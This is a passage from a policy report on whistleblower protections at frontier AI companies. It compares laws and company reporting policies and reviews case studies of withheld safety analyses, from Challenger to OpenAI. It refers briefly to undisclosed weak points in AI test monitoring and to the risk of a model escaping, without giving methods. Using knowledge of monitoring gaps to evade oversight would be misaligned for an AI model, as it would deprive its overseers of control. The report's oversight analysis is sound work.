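| Her manager | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic, or if she reports a violation | Yes, if the danger is to public health or safety, or if she reports a violation | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | Yes |
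| A regulator | Yes, on the same conditions; a danger report must go to the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, on the same conditions, usually after she has told her employer | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | Yes, and also any member of Congress |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | No, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | No |
| A journalist | No | No | In limited cases, for instance if earlier reports brought no action or the danger is imminent | No |

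None of these laws provides a channel to a qualified independent organisation, which the signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked for in 2024. This makes the row for outside evaluators the most surprising, because METR would probably understand the engineer's note faster than a lawyer in the attorney general's office would. Without such a channel, an employee who talks to an evaluator depends on the company's permission, so it matters a great deal what OpenAI had allowed the three researchers it dismissed in October to share.

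Evaluators have little protection. The federal bill covers contractors, but it counts a company as an employer only if it pays the person for work. METR's staff took no payment for investigating OpenAI's agents, so the bill might not cover them. In any case, a company would be more likely to punish an evaluator by ending its access than by dismissing anyone. Lau and colleagues report that California passed laws in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. A future amendment could add certified evaluators to the list of people to whom staff may report risks.

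The American laws covered here don't protect an AI company employee who talks to a journalist, so one who wants to go public has to rely on anonymity. Chambers had more freedom than the engineer would have, because the law for federal civil servants can protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule would still cover a report that the company had misled investors.

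### When the employer gives another reason

Few companies admit to dismissing someone for reporting a risk. Suppose an engineer writes to the attorney general in June, and in August the company dismisses her for copying files to her own laptop, which she did. Whether she wins a retaliation claim then depends mostly on what each side has to prove and how strong the evidence must be.

Under SB 53, an employee who says she was dismissed for reporting a risk must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. It need not be the main reason. An email in which her manager complains about the report would help her case, as would a dismissal soon afterwards. If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate reasons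 even if she had never made the report.

Suppose a judge decides that her report played some part in the dismissal, but also thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her just for copying the files. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires more than 50 per cent, but it would lose under SB 53, because 60 per cent is well short of clear and convincing evidence. To strengthen its case, the company would need records showing that it dismissed other people for copying files, or that it began investigating her before June.

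The federal bill borrows its burdens of proof, with little change, from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee suing under a financial whistleblower law with the same burdens doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. In the European Union the engineer would have less to prove. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. New York's law lets the employer argue in its defence that it acted on other grounds, but doesn't set an equally high standard of proof.

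In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Under a burden of proof like SB 53's, she would have to show that her objections were a protected report and contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the alleged discrimination anyway.

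These rules help only employees whose reports qualify. For example, a warning that a chatbot will harm children one at a time doesn't meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold, so the employee would have to find a violation of law to qualify.

Winning a lawsuit can take years, so SB 53 lets a Californian judge issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. SB 53 also lets a court make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The federal bill would add reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, and would stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Employees would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided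 it within 180 days.

### Objections and replies

Companies have good reasons to worry about trade secrets. The engineer's note might describe how a new model performs or how the company builds its tests, and an official could leak it. SB 53 reduces this risk by protecting only reports made to a short list of people and by exempting staff reports from the state's public records law. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official in order to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not clearly cover a report about a danger that breaks no law, so the engineer would be safer if she could describe the weakness without revealing the secret. Companies have more reason to worry under the EU's rules, which sometimes allow staff to go public.

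Security is a separate concern, because a hacker could use a note about an unrepaired server to plan an attack. This justifies using secure channels and limiting the number of readers, but not keeping the note from the authorities, because the weakness exists whether or not they know about it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to companies' reports on internal models to staff who need to see them. It would be sensible for the attorney general to do the same with employees' reports.

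A third complaint is that the danger standard is vague, and that if any sincere worry counts, the company can't tell which employees it may discipline. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have applied "substantial and specific danger" for decades without requiring a catastrophe before anyone may speak. Judges do have a test to apply, but they will find it harder to estimate the chance that a new model will escape than the chance of accidents on a road with too few police officers. SB 53's numerical threshold makes things worse for the employee, because she has to forecast whether a disaster would kill 40 people or 60, which nobody can do in advance.

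Some reports will be wrong. An employee may misunderstand a test, or expect to be dismissed and file a report to gain protection. The laws protect only reasonable beliefs, which covers honest mistakes but not invented claims. An employer accused of retaliation has a good defense if it recorded its reasons for the dismissal before the report. False alarms also do less harm here than in OpenAI's referrals of violent users, where they can send police to a teenager's home. A false alarm about a test server takes up some engineers' time and leads to a call with the attorney general's office.

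### Gaps that critics name

The Institute for Law & AI considers SB 53 a great improvement overall but gives the fullest list of its weaknesses. The law does not protect contractors, although developers often use them to attack and test models. Its single-incident rule could exclude a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months. The law covers a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself but not one that a person directs, however large.

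Under SB 53, a covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. But the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. If she lacked reasonable cause and the company identified her, it might be able to punish her for using a channel that the law required it to set up.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with revenue of $500 million a year earns in less than 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater deterrent, but many AI staff have more to lose than their wages. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The federal bill doubles back pay but doesn't mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether compensation covers it.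 Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting, as The Legal 500 notes.

The most serious gap is that a report may not lead to any action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established responsibility for catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to tell the state about a danger before it causes an incident. The engineer could make a protected report to the attorney general in June and keep her job, and the company could still run the test in July.

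## Reporting channels inside companies and the evidence on whether they work

The engineer's company could postpone its July test in an afternoon, whereas the attorney general may have no clear power to stop it. Most people try their employer first. Three-quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 for reporting wrongdoing had already raised it inside their organisation, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel but lets them decide much of its design.

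### How a good channel handles a report

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a fairly complete checklist of what a reporting channel needs. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drew most of the 29 items from an international standard, guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblower directive.

If the engineer turns to the channel after her manager refuses to act, she should be able to write, phone or meet someone in person. The channel should also accept warnings like hers, about dangers that may not involve breaking any rule.

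A web portal can give an employee who reports a problem anonymously a case number and a password, so that an investigator can ask her questions, such as which server she means, without learning who she is. Her report could still identify her, even without her name, if only five people maintain that server, so whoever receives it should summarise it before passing it on.

The investigator should not answer to the employee's manager or to anyone responsible for the release date, and should either understand servers or be able to hire someone who does. The institute looks for an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. Those limits may suit a fraud case, but three months is too long for the employee, whose test starts in a few weeks. In a case like hers, someone also needs the authority to postpone the test while the investigator works.

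An employee who reports a problem and gets no feedback can't tell whether the company is investigating or has forgotten her email, so she has to guess whether to go to the attorney general. She should be able to appeal the outcome. A report about a senior executive should go straight to a board committee, because otherwise the executive's subordinates might handle it.

Finally, someone should check how the company treats an employee after she reports. The institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, which is sensible because a manager can punish her at the next pay review. The expert panel on Boeing raised this risk in 2024.

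### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI was the first frontier AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements. The 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced that three-page document. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can use it to report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, while separate, unpublished policies covered other misconduct.

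The table's entries for Anthropic on deadlines, the board and later treatment rely on scores from the Future of Life Institute, which gave a zero wherever it found no information.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or a hotline, for misconduct or any good-faith worry about harm from its AI | Several routes, including an outside hotline, for suspected breaches of the safety framework |
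| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
| Who examines the report | The Compliance team, with subject experts for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Deadlines and feedback | For misconduct, an acknowledgement in two working days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, notice when the review ends | No deadlines found |
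| Line to the board | Compliance may pass a safety concern to the board's safety committee | No separate channel found for reports about top executives |
| Check on later treatment | A possible check 30 to 45 days after the case closes, for complaints such as harassment or retaliation | No 12-month monitoring found |

OpenAI promises less to staff who raise a safety concern than to those who report misconduct, and tells them that a review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may conclude that they are. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring could have been given that conclusion, because the executives had read the warning and had the authority to reject it. For a better result, Compliance would have had to take the matter to the board's safety committee.

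AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies and finds that OpenAI at least partly followed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also finds no way to appeal and no direct route to the safety committee for staff who disagree with an outcome. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy doesn't list the board among the places to take a concern. AIWI also noted that the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

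The weak point in Anthropic's reporting channel is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives the reports, is also responsible for making sure the company follows its safety framework. Any report of a breach is therefore partly a report about the officer's own work. Complaints about the officer go to the president, but this rule helps only when the person reporting recognises the conflict of interest.

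Anthropic does better on the subject that matters most for withheld findings, which is protecting staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, or has suppressed safety results. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for this and OpenAI 2 out of 10. OpenAI did not tick misleading communications to outsiders when the institute asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers. Anthropic and Google scored 10 for protecting staff who take AI risks to outside safety bodies, and OpenAI scored 0. The institute published those scores in July 2026, about three months before OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

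The overall scores are less informative. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. But the institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes that feature. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, nearly level with the other two.

A good written policy is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. Meta scored 4.7, ahead of the other five developers. Yet it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left.

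### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, AIWI began asking AI companies to publish their internal reporting policies. More than 30 organisations and experts supported the request, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (AIWI, 2025). AIWI considers publishing the policy a minimum and would also like companies to publish evidence that the channel works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of reporters who later left. According to AIWI, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 per cent published some statistics on their cases.

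AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their complaints policies, because a description of a complaints procedure contains no trade secrets. Publication lets outsiders compare a policy with the law, and lets staff read it without asking for a copy. AIWI accepts that publication doesn't prove that a channel is safe to use.

The companies reacted differently. OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms with the group but said it was already rewriting the policy. AIWI credited Anthropic as the first to publish without a scandal or pressure from a regulator. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI contacted its employees about the campaign. That account comes from Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions. The Information reported that OpenAI,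 Anthropic and others had also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

As of June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index with a public whistleblowing policy. Google and Alibaba cover the subject in general codes of conduct. Meta's code refers to a policy that outsiders cannot access, and the company told the institute it was developing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk. The institute found no public policy from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, though xAI and Mistral say they have one.

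### Thirty whistleblowers

Nobody has yet measured how often these channels stop a dangerous decision. The nearest evidence concerns whistleblowers in other industries.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range. For example, they estimated that 17 to 20 of the 30 people (57 to 67 per cent) suffered retaliation.

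At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside other motives. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 per cent had some financial incentive. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider.

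Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI companies. They want it to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, and they want penalties high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. They would also ban retaliation by employers and give witness protection to people who receive threats. The office should accept anonymous tips, secure its computers against anyone trying to identify the senders, and have enough staff to read the tips it receives. It should also publicise itself, build trust through endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

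Several of these ideas would also work inside a company, particularly the advice service. An engineer who can first ask a confidential adviser whether her concern is worth reporting is less likely to drop it.

### Cases that nobody hears about

All 30 whistleblowers in the sample reported successfully, and most became well known. The sample leaves out people who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet, and those whose reports led nowhere. So the study can't show why some people spoke up and others stayed silent, and its retaliation rate isn't the risk an AI engineer would face today. That risk could be lower, because a dismissal helps make a case famous, or higher, if the people whom employers frightened most never spoke. Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce it by noting what was known about colleagues who had stayed silent.

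The impression that internal channels fail also rests on incomplete evidence. The reporter who wrote Transformer's article has worked extensively with whistleblowers and says almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press. But employees whose problems were fixed internally have no reason to call a reporter.

AIWI cites SEC figures in which 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises staff to be very cautious about internal channels for this reason. If three-quarters of all reporters had reported internally first, the same share as among the SEC's award winners, they would have faced retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. Part of the difference arises because an employer can't punish a report to the SEC that it doesn't know about. Nobody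 has counted the people who reported internally, saw the problem fixed and never contacted the SEC. If there are many of them, reporting internally is much safer than it appears from the 95 per cent figure.

AIWI's own collection of AI and technology cases has the same limit. AIWI built it from cases that had already reached the public, so a warning that had no effect was unlikely to be included. The collection covers six named whistleblowers and 16 cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports some effect on the company in every named case. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, which may reflect worse problems, braver staff or more attention from reporters.

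### Who finds wrongdoing, and whether money helps

Insiders are the main source of useful tips. They made up at least 90 per cent of Beri and Baker's sample and 62 per cent of whistleblowers in SEC figures from 2024 that the two researchers cite.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information leads to. Its programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. It also has to sift through many useless tips. In the 2024 financial year, it received about 25,000 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, found that rewards make people more likely to report. The evidence conflicts on whether money weakens the wish to do the right thing. In a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive 15 to 25 per cent of any money recovered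 still gave integrity, altruism and justice as their main motives. Half reported stress-related health problems.

Whistleblower rewards would give AI staff little incentive to report under present penalties. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so an award in the SEC's range of 10 to 30 per cent would pay $100,000 to $300,000, a fraction of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. This supports Beri and Baker's view that awards at AI companies may need to exceed the SEC's percentages unless penalties are much larger.

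### When more reports are good news

In the largest study of internal channels, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, according to AIWI's summary of the study.

One likely reason is that a company that hears about a problem early can fix it before a regulator arrives. But the study shows only an association. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case collecting more complaints would not by itself lower a company's fines.

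An invented example shows why the number of reports is a poor measure of trouble. Staff at one company notice 50 safety problems and report one in ten, so managers receive five reports. Staff at another notice 20 problems and report three in four, so managers receive 15. The second company gets three times as many reports, but only five of its problems go unreported, compared with 45 at the first.

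Managers see only the problems that staff report. To estimate how many go unreported, they can take the problems that an audit or automatic monitoring has uncovered, ask which ones staff already knew about, and count how many of those anyone had reported. If staff knew about ten and had reported one, they are probably frightened or don't know where to report. If they had reported eight, a small number of reports overall is reassuring. AI companies are well placed to try this because they keep detailed records of what their agents do.

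A company can also survey its staff. The Future of Life Institute counts it as good practice if at least 70 per cent agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. An outside firm should run the survey, since frightened people won't trust one from their own managers. The company can also track how many people leave within a year or two of reporting a concern, and what share of reports are anonymous, because a rising share may mean that people have become more afraid to give their names. The institute gave all nine developers a zero for measuring how well their channels work.

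The evidence on what AI staff think of their companies' reporting channels comes mainly from AIWI's interviews with current and former employees and contractors. A large share did not know or understand their company's system. One interviewee found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone had taken the training on internal reporting. AIWI gives no percentages, and people worried about their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

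### Tracing leaks

According to AIWI, anonymous insiders told journalists in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of leaks. Given a news article containing leaked information, the tool searched internal messages, emails and documents for matching material and identified which employees had had access to it. AIWI did not ask the companies in its collection to confirm such accounts.

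OpenAI has a real security problem. A rival or a foreign government would pay well for details of how it trains its models, and any company with secrets this valuable would want to know who had opened a stolen file. Someone who sells those details leaves much the same traces as someone who talks to a reporter. OpenAI (2026) said in its January statement on the policy that revealing trade secrets remains prohibited because of the technology's importance to US national security, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

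But the same search would work on a lawful report. If the engineer wrote to a member of Congress, and the member quoted two sentences of her note in a public letter, the security team could feed the letter into the tool as easily as a news article. OpenAI promises staff in its policy that they may go to Congress or a regulator without telling the company. It also promises that it cannot see who sent an anonymous message through its hotline, but a search of who had access to the facts in the message could still identify the sender.

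Fear of such a search may discourage staff from reporting even if nobody ever runs one. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and staff may bring complaints to its security investigators, among others. An employee who has heard about the tool might reasonably avoid the investigators.

A company can keep a leak-tracing tool and still protect people who report. It could forbid searches based on material from its own hotline, a regulator, a legislator or a court. Someone outside the security team could approve any other search, and the board's audit committee could review a log of approved searches. Staff would also need to know the rules. OpenAI's January policy sets no limits on tracing leaks.

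## What the cases share, where they differ, and why the pattern arises

A reporting channel helps when an analysis is stuck below someone who would act on it, but in most of the eight cases the people in charge already had the analysis and let it go no further. The last column of the table shows how long it took outsiders to learn of each analysis after staff produced it.

| Analysis | Holder | Who should have had it | Kind of failure | Reason given | How it came out | Time taken |
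|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New worst-case figures for a reactor accident, 1964–65 | Atomic Energy Commission | The congressional committee overseeing it | Dilution; suppression when a campaigner asked | No report existed, only drafts | Freedom of information request and threat of a lawsuit | 8 years |
| Cost of the Medicare drug benefit, 2003 | Medicare's chief actuary | Members of Congress and staff who asked | Suppression | The agency's head decides what goes to Congress | The administration's own announcement and an anonymous fax | 7 months |
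| A pilot's ten-second reaction in a simulator, 2012 | Boeing | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing's programme heads | Non-escalation | No rule required Boeing to share it | Congressional investigation after two crashes | About 8 years |
| Surveys of teenagers, 2019–20, and the Mercury experiment, 2020 | Meta | Senators who asked | Suppression of the surveys; Mercury disputed | Secrecy protects frank debate; Mercury was flawed | A former employee's copies; a lawsuit | About 2 years; 5 years |
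| How OpenAI launched and reviewed its models, 2022–23 | Chief executive and managers | OpenAI's board | Non-escalation, or suppression if the chief executive knowingly misled the board | "Misunderstandings"; ChatGPT was a minor launch | A director's memo, then interviews and testimony | About 18 months |
| Reviewers' assessment of a violent user, 2025 | OpenAI | Police, who had no clear right to it | Overruling | The threat was not "credible and imminent" | OpenAI told police after the shooting; press reports | 8 months |
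| Warnings about monitoring during tests, 2026 | OpenAI's executives | The executives; no outsider had a clear right | Overruling of emails; non-escalation of alerts | Tests had to keep to the release schedule | Employees spoke to a newspaper | Several months |
| Weak points in monitoring, 2026 | Anthropic | Legislators weighing AI bills, who had no right to it | Dilution | Presumably, to avoid helping attackers | An outside review, in general terms only | About 2 months; details still private |

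### What recurs and what doesn't

Four of the analyses were relevant to scheduled decisions: the vote on reactor insurance, the votes on the Medicare bill, the certification of the 737 MAX, and the product release that OpenAI's executives cited when they refused extra monitoring. A schedule gives whoever holds an analysis a reason to stall, since its findings do less damage after the decision. It also makes a withheld analysis easier to notice, because people who need it by a certain day are more likely to complain if they don't get it.

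Single gatekeepers are less common than the Medicare case might suggest. Thomas Scully stood between the actuary and Congress, and Boeing relied on its chief technical pilot to describe the flight software to the FAA's training office. But five commissioners made the decision at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and managers and lawyers were both involved at Meta. Staff can sometimes appeal to someone above a single gatekeeper, but when all of management agrees to withhold a finding, they can only take it outside the organization.

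In four cases the organisation is also on record telling outsiders something more reassuring: the AEC's letter to the committee, Scully's $400 billion figure, Boeing's description of its software as an addition to an existing system, and Mark Zuckerberg's testimony. In a fifth, California alleges that OpenAI misdescribed the controls on its tests. Anthropic, by contrast, gave the same "low" rating in its public and internal versions.

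The AI companies' findings came out in months, while Brookhaven's and Boeing's took about eight years. AI companies may leak more, or reporters may watch them more closely. But the comparison is skewed, because a list compiled in 2026 can include only the recent findings that came out quickly. A finding from 2024 that takes eight years to surface will stay hidden until 2032.

The cases differ in intent and legality. Scully gave an order, but the records on Boeing's ten-second finding contain none. The Government Accountability Office thought Scully had broken a spending law, whereas the FAA found no breach of its rules by Boeing. The analyses were not always right either. The actuary's estimate proved too high, and no American reactor has had the accident that Brookhaven described. A rule aimed only at people who deliberately hide accurate findings would not have covered most of the eight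 cases.

### Reluctance to deliver bad news

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the *MUM effect*, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". It appears even when the messenger has nothing to lose. In a 1979 experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, strangers returned more good-news cards than bad-news cards, except in Madrid. A later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, suggests that messengers privately fear distressing the recipient more than they worry about how they look.

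Hierarchy seems to make this worse. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, review studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. They also interviewed 40 employees who were studying part-time for business degrees, 34 of whom had at least once kept an important concern from a boss. The concern they mentioned most often was the performance of a colleague or superior, and just over a third mentioned problems with how the organisation worked. The most common reason for staying silent was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The study is better evidence for people's reasons than for how often they stay silent, because it sampled only 40 business students and counted anyone who had stayed silent even once.

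The AEC example fits fairly well, since the commissioners learned of Brookhaven's worst case months after Clifford Beck, the steering committee's chair, did. Beck may have wanted to offer a solution along with the problem. That is a respectable motive, but the delay still left the commissioners with less time.

The MUM effect is messengers' reluctance to pass on bad news, so it doesn't explain the Medicare case. Richard Foster, the actuary, shared his figures with the White House and was willing to share them with Congress until Scully, who already had them, ordered him not to and threatened him.

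### Organisational silence

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked why whole workforces withhold information about problems. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version for managers, attributes this to the fears and beliefs of top managers. They fear criticism, especially from below, and tend to assume that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore ask for little feedback and react badly to what they get, so staff conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers may then mistake the silence for agreement.

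Such beliefs can spread on little evidence. If an employee dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason, whether or not it was. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, with few details made public, could have the same effect.

Before those dismissals, however, OpenAI's staff did speak up about monitoring. Only the theory's point about futility fits, since the executives they emailed turned them down.

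Meta's researchers also wrote down what they found. The lawyers who wanted softer wording were worried about investigators and plaintiffs, whereas the managers Morrison and Milliken describe are afraid of hearing bad news themselves. Morrison and Milliken sensibly advise managers to seek out honest feedback and reward those who give it, but this wouldn't remove the lawyers' motive.

### Estimates shaped to win approval

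*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, using the estimate available at the decision to build and adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects, by an average of 28 per cent across the whole sample. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

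Flyvbjerg and his co-authors infer motive from this pattern. If the errors were honest, they should fall on both sides of the true cost and become less common as forecasters gain experience. The errors do neither, so they conclude that *strategic misrepresentation* explains the data best, although the 2002 paper does not claim final proof. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) defines the term as deliberately and systematically distorting information for strategic purposes, and says bluntly that it amounts to lying.

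The same pattern can also arise without deception. Suppose forecasters guess too high as often as too low, and legislators approve only the projects that look affordable. The approved projects will then include a disproportionate share of the low guesses, which will overrun. This probably explains part of the gap, but a profession that kept records could have learned to allow for it in 70 years.

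The psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributed the overruns to sincere optimism. After a public exchange in 2003 and long private discussions, he and Flyvbjerg agreed that both optimism and deception contribute. Optimism is nearly always present, and deception becomes more important as money and political pressure increase.

Boeing's conduct in 2013 fits this account, since employees chose how to describe the new software to avoid extra certification work and training. The ten-second finding doesn't fit, because the two people running the programme didn't know about it and so couldn't have hidden it to win approval.

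In the Medicare case, two forecasting offices each reached their figures honestly, and Scully withheld one set without distorting either. An auditor can catch a distorted forecast by redoing the calculations, but that won't reveal that an equally credible forecast is missing.

As a remedy, Flyvbjerg recommends starting from the results of similar projects, which he calls taking the outside view. This works even if nobody discloses the internal estimate. In his data, 48 tunnels cost an average of 36 per cent more than their estimates. Adding 36 per cent to the invented rail tunnel's published estimate of 100 million gives 136 million, close to the withheld figure of 140 million. Members of parliament could have done this calculation themselves and seen that the tunnel would probably exceed their limit of 120 million. But the method needs a few dozen finished projects of the same kind, and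 nobody has such a record for frontier AI.

### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which an organisation kept reviewing a known danger and kept deciding that it was acceptable.

In January 1986 NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger after an unusually cold night in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold to hold back the hot gas. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they told NASA this in a conference call the evening before the launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy, of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said he was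 appalled by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, the centre's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Thiokol then left the call for about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. the company recommended launching. Soon afterwards Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals. The launch director, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters and Aldrich all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds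 after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Boisjoly told the commission that managers had every right to do so. The decision inside NASA is harder to classify. Reinartz accepted that he had decided not to take the matter higher, and Mulloy said it was an issue for their level, which they had resolved. This sounds like non-escalation, but it comes close to suppression because the launch team had asked its members to call if any problems arose, at a meeting Mulloy attended that afternoon, and Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich.

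Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that he changed his mind because that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it. When asked to put a number on the danger, Boisjoly had said he had no data to do it with.

### Normalised deviance and structural secrecy

The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan at first expected to write about misconduct too. But according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. She called what had gone wrong the *normalisation of deviance*, the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standards as routine.

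The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, set out how this works. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals. When it did, engineers studied the damage, judged that the joint could tolerate it and let the next flight go. That decision became a precedent. Engineers treated later damage as within experience, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so they accepted more and more damage. After a flight in January 1985, which followed three very cold nights, they found that gas had got past the first seal and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the tests got low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return.

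This is why Boisjoly had no numbers a year later. Similarly, Boeing did not repeat its failure analyses after making its software more powerful. Meta did something similar if the school districts are right that it dropped Project Mercury when it could have improved the study's design. An organisation that puts off a test can later reject a warning for lack of proof, without anyone hiding anything.

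Vaughan's other explanation is *structural secrecy*, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication within the layers of an administration. After serious seal damage in 1985, for example, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last, and neither Aldrich nor the two other officials knew about the constraint or the waivers.

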